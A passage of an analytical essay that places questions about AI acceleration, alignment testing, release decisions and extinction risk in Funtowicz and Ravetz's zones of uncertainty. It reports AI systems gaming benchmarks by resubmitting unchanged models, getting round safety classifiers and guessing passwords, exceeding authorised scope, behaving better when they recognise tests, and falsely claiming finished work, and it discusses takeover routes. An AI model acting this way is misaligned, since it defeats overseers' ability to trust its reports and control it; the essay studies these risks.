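A simplified example, which is not the AI Futures model, shows why this matters. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and the next doubling takes four months. Eight doublings would bring it to 10,240 hours, or about five working years. If every doubling takes four months, all eight take 32 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take about 23 months, and the horizon would pass any finite length before month 40. If each takes 10% more time, they take about 46 months. Over the first two or three doublings, the three curves differ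 by only a few weeks or months, which is too little to detect reliably with estimates as noisy as METR's.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The second-hand figure of a doubling every 3.6 months also works out to about tenfold a year, so if it is right, the slowdown hadn't arrived by November. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts are misleading. He says that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His data have the advantage of coming from actual work, but staff choose which tasks to give the models, and those choices may change as the models improve.

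### What the laboratories measure

AI companies can observe the automation of their own research, which ought to make the question easier to answer. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

The share of research work that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because people have to check what AI produces.

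Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed, which it reaches when AI accelerates the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, having found no sustained twofold speed-up.

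METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result from METR's 5 November report: since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also said that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

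Even this result doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its line, because the interval extends to both sides of 2. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. The threshold also concerns acceleration *caused by AI*, and METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts METR raised about its own calculation: the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

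In informal polls, employees gave a far higher estimate, saying that the latest model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because an individual can work much faster without the company doing so. If programmers finish their code in a tenth of the time but still wait a week for an experiment to run, the project hardly speeds up.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this drawback in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, which may well be a good reason for secrecy.

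METR has tried a measure that doesn't depend on a company's private data. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, spending roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best models improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The remaining gains were hard to find because contestants had already made dozens of improvements. Newer models may do better.

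### What more data could settle

Ordinary research could address some of the disagreement over question 3. More model releases would narrow the interval around 1.9. Independent raters could check the 26% figure if Anthropic published its definition of "leads" and gave them a sample of the work. Repeating the speed contest with each new generation of models would show whether AI's contribution grows. Over a few years, horizon measurements would show whether doublings are getting shorter, provided METR can keep producing sufficiently long tasks.

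How well progress on checkable tasks predicts progress in research is a methodological question. Studies that score the same models on both kinds of work would help answer it, but experts would still have to decide which research tasks are representative and what counts as a good idea.

The remaining uncertainty is epistemological. Nobody can test what happens after AI takes over most of the research, because no laboratory has reached that stage. Progress might meet an obstacle that doesn't matter yet, such as a shortage of experiments worth running. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Assessors who keep revising their list of what could matter are close to what Funtowicz and Ravetz call the border with ignorance.

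The decision stakes are high because the potential harm is large and because people disagree about what to do. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Evidence that this acceleration will come early strengthens the case for slowing down, so people who disagree about slowing down will also contest that evidence.

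Question 3 therefore belongs in the outer zone on either axis. Forecasters should first say exactly what they expect to happen, then publish how far the date moves when their weakest assumptions change. People outside the companies, including those who would bear the risks and don't work on AI, need enough access to challenge those assumptions. The decision in question 3 is when safeguards must be ready, and it needn't wait for an agreed date. Developers and governments can tie the safeguards to a measured sign, such as a stated speed-up, set low enough to leave time for the work. How early the warning should come depends on how much delay they would accept to avoid being late, and more data on time horizons won't settle that.

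## Where questions about alignment fall

Alignment research has to supply many of the safeguards developers would need before AI does AI research without people. Some of this work falls in each of Funtowicz and Ravetz's zones, though these placements are again inferences from their definitions. Testing a training fix (question 4) is applied science, deciding whether a model is safe enough to release (question 5) is professional consultancy, and asking whether present methods will work on systems more capable than their overseers (question 6) is post-normal science.

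### Scoring a training fix

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested fixes for ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to decide what to try next. The ten failures, each narrowly defined, include sycophancy, power seeking, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. "Deception", for example, means that a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false.

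Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the fix had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A fix that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring the hardest one. If a fix closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 70% on another and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is zero.

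A fix was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A decline counted as clear if the 95% interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model's score. This check is lenient because a small decline can pass if the test is noisy enough.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked fix beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The fixes they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On almost every failure, these fixes reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke that behaviour.

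Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, spent up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best fix closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get that far.

The contest was less even than it sounds. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' best fix was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of that many noisy results favours lucky ones. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can produce large numbers of promising methods, which people can then refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

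### Why question 4 is applied science

Question 4 is whether a fix reduces a specified behaviour on a specified test. The purpose is simple, the researchers control the setting, and Chen and colleagues have published their code, so another laboratory could rerun a fix and should get the same result, apart from random variation.

The noise in these scores is technical uncertainty, and some of the agents tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Repeating the training from several random starting points and reporting the spread of scores would remove most of the advantage of resubmitting. People should also grade a sample of the answers themselves, because on some benchmarks the only grader is another language model.

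The stakes are usually low because a research team can drop a fix that doesn't work, but they are higher if an error in the score could change a decision about release.

The experiment doesn't show what happens with failures that nobody has specified. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title, which includes "well-characterized", is more accurate. Without a benchmark, an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, and that these could become dangerous in stronger models. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. This might work for failures that develop gradually, but it is hard to see how it would predict a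 failure unlike any in the record.

Even a fix for a known failure can be very narrow. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Anthropic also cautions that audits like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Showing that a fix closes 40% of the gap on these deception benchmarks would be a finding of applied science, but showing that it makes the model honest would need much more evidence.

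### Deciding whether to release a model

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July. In August it raised the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models. It kept that rating in September in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

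Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, but the risk rating had got worse. Anthropic says it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. There is no formula for how much a good audit should count against a bad incident, so somebody had to weigh them.

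The earlier "very low" rating also depended on judgement. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale, and that it showed no new worrying tendencies. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, monitoring of internal use had caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, trying to get into a service illegitimately. In one case, an unfinished version of the model was logged out of a service by accident and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish its task and had no independent goal. Another competent assessor might give more weight to the fact that it broke a restriction at all.

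Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Astra may have broken restrictions more often than Opus 5, or in more harmful ways, but outsiders can't tell without comparable figures for the two models.

Both decisions resemble a consultant's work because each concerned a particular model, the evidence was inconclusive, and the company was responsible for the result. The uncertainty in question 5 is mainly methodological, since competent people can disagree about which tests to trust and how to combine them.

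The placement is less secure on the vertical axis, decision stakes. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model, and nobody in the dispute wants a catastrophe. But people outside the company would suffer much of the harm, and they never agreed that "low" was good enough. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies control deployment within a single organisation, although actors disagree about how much risk is unacceptable. Question 5 stays in the middle zone only while the possible harm is recoverable and the people affected broadly accept the standard. Releasing a model that could do large-scale, irreversible damage would be a post-normal problem even if the tests were the same.

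### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasons for a release decision so that other people can check them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe it as made up of claims, argument and evidence. The main claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Narrower claims support it, and each needs evidence, such as a test result or a record of how a safeguard performed. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. In the framework Barrett and colleagues use, the case also includes the strongest objections and the remaining risk.

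Anthropic's August *Risk Report* has much the same structure. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and alignment tests. Each on its own supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

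How much four moderate reasons together lower the estimated chance of hidden misalignment depends on how independent they are. As an invented example, suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each reason cuts the odds to a third. If the reasons are independent, they cut the odds 81-fold, leaving a chance of about 0.3%. If all four in effect repeat the same information, they count only once, and the chance is about 8%.

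*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a safety assessment can mislead if it treats related results as independent. Ten papers may all rely on one theory of how models behave. Even if each paper is sound within its stated uncertainty, an assessor who treats them as independent will be overconfident. The other main concern is that researchers can't safely put a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to measure something else, such as honesty on a test, and then judge how relevant it is.

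OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training runs as well. The developer would have to write such a case before the model was finished, so much of the evidence would come from earlier models. Somebody would have to judge whether the new model was likely to resemble them.

Barrett and colleagues worry instead that a company could produce a convincing safety case that no one there understands. Developers are under pressure to release quickly, and AI can now write documents that look coherent. They suggest checking whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and asking that person to list what they don't understand. They devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company, but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

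### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that signs of this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

Recognition at that rate needn't distort the results much. A model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.8% instead of 1%. It would have to recognise 90% of the tests to bring the measured rate down to 0.1%.

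A model may recognise a test without showing it, so the true rate of recognition could be higher. Recognition may also be most common in the tests where it does the most damage. A test that gives a model an unusually good chance to do something terrible probably looks less like ordinary work than a test for flattery does.

Anthropic found elevated awareness of being tested in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. It used real company code and material from real sessions to make its tests harder to recognise, and concluded that this awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its assessment. But the August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that awareness might be more widespread than Anthropic believed. Running more of the same tests wouldn't resolve this doubt, because a model that recognised the earlier tests would presumably recognise the new ones too.

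### Getting a second opinion

A release decision needs a second opinion as much as a diagnosis does. By the 1993 definitions, a developer's safety staff are closer to employed experts than to consultants, so the uncertainties may look smaller to them. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" is some evidence against this, since the company was admitting more uncertainty about products it was selling. But it still chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what level of risk was acceptable.

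Outsiders have had some part in these judgements since 2025. Anthropic gave the full text of a pilot risk report to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether its redactions in the public version were appropriate. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

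An embedded evaluator could see how a model behaved during training and internal use, which someone testing only the finished product would miss. This makes the evaluator a better consultant, but the developer is still the client. OpenAI, for example, had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient chooses a second doctor for her own protection, but here the company chooses the evaluator and other people bear much of the risk.

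Illinois law requires audits, so a company there can't drop them when they become inconvenient. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its own policy even if that policy is too weak. For a real second opinion, someone outside the company would have to examine the same evidence and say whether they would release the model. The public would learn most from where that person and the company disagreed.

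### Systems more capable than their overseers

Question 6 involves doubt about both whether the methods will work and whose intentions they should serve. Engineers could completely solve the first problem without resolving the second.

The first doubt is epistemological, because nobody can yet test a method on a system that exceeds its overseers at nearly everything, including hiding mistakes. Models already outperform people at some kinds of work. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, but Anthropic's staff could tell from working with it that it wasn't close to replacing them. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. Methods that work on these models may fail on a model that does neither.

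Barrett and colleagues tried their approach on a case of this kind, the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. An assessor of the robotics company's coding agent could base much of the argument on measurements of the system. There is no superhuman AI to measure, so an argument about it has to rest on theory, and the assessor has to ask what supports that theory. Barrett and colleagues add that an inability to understand highly advanced AI may itself be useful to know about. It could be a reason to wait, though how good a reason depends on the downsides of delaying.

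The second doubt is ethical. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the police shouldn't use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive task.

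Amazon and the ACLU applied different standards of safety. Amazon judged the software by the uses it had specified, while the ACLU was concerned with anyone the police might misidentify. Improving the software would reduce mistakes, but it wouldn't settle which standard should apply.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which neither option is better but the choice may matter very much. Measurement can't rank such options, so people have to decide which values they will stand for.

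The same problem affects tests of alignment. Anthropic scores its models partly on how well they follow a "constitution", the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and Opus 5 did particularly well. A perfect score would show that a model followed Anthropic's intentions, but it wouldn't reassure someone who objected to them. The more capable the system, the harder it would be for that person to avoid its effects.

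Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz want people to have ways to dissent while developers are designing, training and deploying a system. They make those who develop and govern the system responsible for mediating between conflicting values. But a developer has its own interests in the outcome, so it is a poor mediator when people object to its plans. Somebody independent should at least hear those objections and publish the developer's reply.

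### Whether iteration will solve it

The opposing view is that alignment is an engineering problem. Engineers build a system, find out what goes wrong, fix it and try again. They don't usually need a theory of every future machine before they start.

Two experiments offer evidence for this view. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is a fair stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

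The Sonnet result is weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues reserved Petri as a final test, but Sonnet 5 was being optimised for its Petri score, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already received some alignment training.

A more basic objection is that iteration corrects only the errors that people notice. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory, and the mistake had done no great harm. If researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI system is safe, the company may deploy it, and it could cause catastrophic harm before anyone discovers the error.

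Using AI to do the research could make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People caught those cases but may miss subtler ones.

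This objection doesn't apply to every round of development. Current models mostly fail in ways that people can survive and learn from, as Anthropic did when it revised its rating. The two sides disagree about whether dangerous failures will first appear in small, recoverable forms. If they do, engineers can fix them one generation at a time. But if a system could behave well until it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly, the earlier rounds would have created false confidence.

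The absence of a disaster so far is little help in deciding between these possibilities. Zvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it is only modest evidence against a rising risk, and a simple calculation supports him. If the chance of disaster were 1% a year, the chance of three years without one would be about 97%. At 10% a year, it would still be about 73%. Three years without a disaster therefore favour the lower estimate by only about four to three, and they are even weaker evidence about the next model if the risk grows with capability.

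Iteration also needs an agreed target, because engineers can make a system follow its specification more closely every month while other people still object to the specification. The engineering view is right about much of the work, since it turns parts of question 6 into versions of question 4. It may also be right that the methods will work, but nobody can confirm that in advance. This uncertainty puts question 6 in the outer zone, and the conflict over whose intentions count would put it there anyway.

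Developers who rely on iteration should say beforehand which failures would make them stop. They should increase capability in steps small enough to check for those failures, and have people who don't share their assumptions check too. The people these systems will affect also need a chance to object to the specification before training starts, while it is still easy to change.

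## Where questions about extinction fall

Question 7 (whether a named physical route could kill everyone) falls mostly under professional consultancy, though some of the calculations are applied science. Question 8 (the probability of extinction through AI by 2100) is post-normal because nobody can remove the uncertainty. Question 9 (whether frontier development should slow down because of that risk) is also post-normal, mainly because people want different things from the decision. These placements are again inferences from Funtowicz and Ravetz's definitions.

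### Whether a physical route could kill everyone

Killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

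In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

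The team examined three routes. The conclusions in this table draw on Vermeer's article and on The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report:

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction like this |
| Engineered disease | Possibly | The team couldn't tell whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out |
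| Deliberate heating of the climate | Yes, in principle | It was unclear how AI would help to bring this about |

To cause extinction, an AI would need to aim for it, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and be able to keep going without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks none of these scenarios could happen by accident.

The nuclear result relies on a bounding calculation, which assumes the worst case and checks whether even that would cause extinction. Vermeer supposes that an AI launches all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. He similarly calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.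 *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists bounding analysis among the engineering methods that are still uncommon or new in AI.

Part of the question of whether a nuclear war could cause human extinction is applied science, because two competent people who compare the same stockpile with the same area of farmland should get the same answer. Predicting how survivors would cope with the cold afterwards takes more judgement, because it depends on models of climate, farming and trade that nobody can test at full scale. But experts don't have to agree on one model if every reasonable model predicts that enough people would survive.

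Physical limits help less when the margin is narrow or there is no fixed quantity to count. The team couldn't settle the question for engineered disease. It also couldn't have proved its general hypothesis by examining three routes, because however many scenarios failed, one convincing scenario would still refute it. The report describes the climate route as a "potential falsification".

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three routes. The group also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does, and that an AI in control could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the country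 surrendered.

The first objection holds for AI in general but doesn't affect a question about one named route. The second changes the question to whether an AI could gain control of a society, and a count of warheads doesn't put a limit on that. The Dutch figure also understates what conquest required, because a foreign army was already in the country.

If the vertical axis measures conflict, question 7 stays in the middle zone, because nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction and the dispute is mostly about which protections work and what they cost. Better monitoring of pandemics, which Vermeer recommends, would be useful even if no disease could kill everyone. If the axis measures the size of the stakes, as in the chapter in von Schomberg's collection, any threat to the species belongs in the outer zone. Reducing nuclear arsenals, which Vermeer also recommends, would belong there on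 either reading, because governments disagree about whether it would make them safer.

A second team should analyse the same route without seeing the first team's answer, and both should report how far the worst case falls short. They shouldn't publish everything, since a detailed account of a workable route could help someone use it. Vetted reviewers could check the unpublished parts.

### Why the numbers for "doom" differ

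Researchers often call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The estimates below come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
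| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given | Axios |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | The next decade | Los Angeles Times |

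Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so these figures don't show who is most worried.

The period a question covers matters as much as the event. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of extinction between 2026 and 2100 would be about 54% (1 − 0.9^7.4). Someone could therefore answer "10%" for a decade and "54%" for the longer period without changing their mind. If the risk were instead concentrated in a few dangerous years, the two answers would be much closer. The Los Angeles Times article gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade", but the summary above it says "this decade", which ends several years earlier.

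Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him saying on the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", though he thought 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. These statements are consistent if he means the number to express how worried people should be rather than to measure the risk.

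### Surveys and a tournament

A survey has the advantage that everyone answers the same question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

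*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 English wording of the general question, which was about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024, and the median rose from 5% to 10%.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in responses. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answer. In 2024, 51% of respondents to three versions of the question gave at least 10%. The share in 2023 was between 37.8% and 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

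The question includes permanent disempowerment and sets no deadline, so a consistent respondent's answer to question 8 could be no higher than their answer to this one, and might be much lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean answer of 14.4% in 2023 for a version with a 100-year limit.

The sample is another problem, because people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The people who ran the survey also think that researchers at the leading companies were under-represented, because those companies now publish less. At a Harvard event about the risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before hearing the speakers, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical, and people who choose to answer a survey may not be either.

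The wording of a question can also have a large effect on the answers. The researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The team that ran the survey couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is older but came closer to question 8, because it covered extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though they had an incentive to listen, so more discussion evidently wasn't enough to remove this eightfold difference.

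Funtowicz and Ravetz objected to risk studies that rely on guesses collected from experts, and these surveys consist of such guesses. Readers can treat the results as opinions, but somebody who puts the 10% into a cost-benefit calculation and presents the result as a finding about the world is misusing them.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

A different approach is to break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which concerns AI systems that can make plans and understand their own strategic position. In estimating each probability, he assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

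| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
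| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities makes the result very sensitive to small differences in them. If all six steps have a probability of 0.6, the result is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. If each has a probability of 0.9, it is 53%. Two people could therefore agree that every step is more likely than not and still give estimates of the outcome that differ more than elevenfold.

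The result also depends on the number of steps. Suppose an analyst splits each of the six steps in two and gives every new step 0.9, because 0.9 feels right for something fairly likely. The result falls from 53% to 28%, although nothing about AI has changed. To keep the same total, each half-step would need a probability of about 0.95, and few people can tell whether they are 90% or 95% sure of something. A chain can also underestimate the total risk because it covers only one way that things could go wrong.

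Carlsmith's figures are rough judgements, and nobody can run the sequence repeatedly to see how often it ends badly. People can mostly only compare his chain with other untested chains, which is the situation Funtowicz and Ravetz describe for computer models. The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement. If two people differ only about the third step, how hard alignment is, and give it 40% and 80%, one total will be twice the other. They can then look for evidence about that step instead of arguing about the overall risk. Some of that evidence could come from work like the tests of training fixes in question 4.

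### Whether to use probabilities at all

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods for estimating such risks in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results were for policy. They found no single best method.

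The doomsday argument is one method of estimating how long humanity will last, and it needs no evidence about any particular danger. If we are living at a random point in human history, there is a 95% chance that more than 5% of that history is already over. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so its whole history would probably last less than six million years. Even someone who accepts this reasoning learns almost nothing from it about the risk from AI before 2100.

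Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend wider use of structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They also found that people in the field often repeat poorly made estimates even when better ones exist. A famous researcher's p(doom) with no stated method could easily be repeated in this way.

They nevertheless believe people need numbers, because governments have to decide which dangers to work on first, and a technology that reduces one risk may increase another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly defends subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, although no "objective" probability is available. Without numbers, people would still make these comparisons, but others would find it harder to see or challenge them.

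Gutfraind and Bier make the case for methods that don't need probabilities. In a standard probabilistic risk assessment, the analyst lists every harmful event, estimates how often each would happen (*f*) and how much harm it would do (*c*), and adds up the products:

*R* = *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + …

Listing possible events and estimating their frequencies works well when the events are clear and the frequencies are the main difficulty. It works badly when nobody can complete the list, because one missing event could outweigh all the others. An intelligent adversary adds to the problem because it can respond to the defences and change the frequencies.

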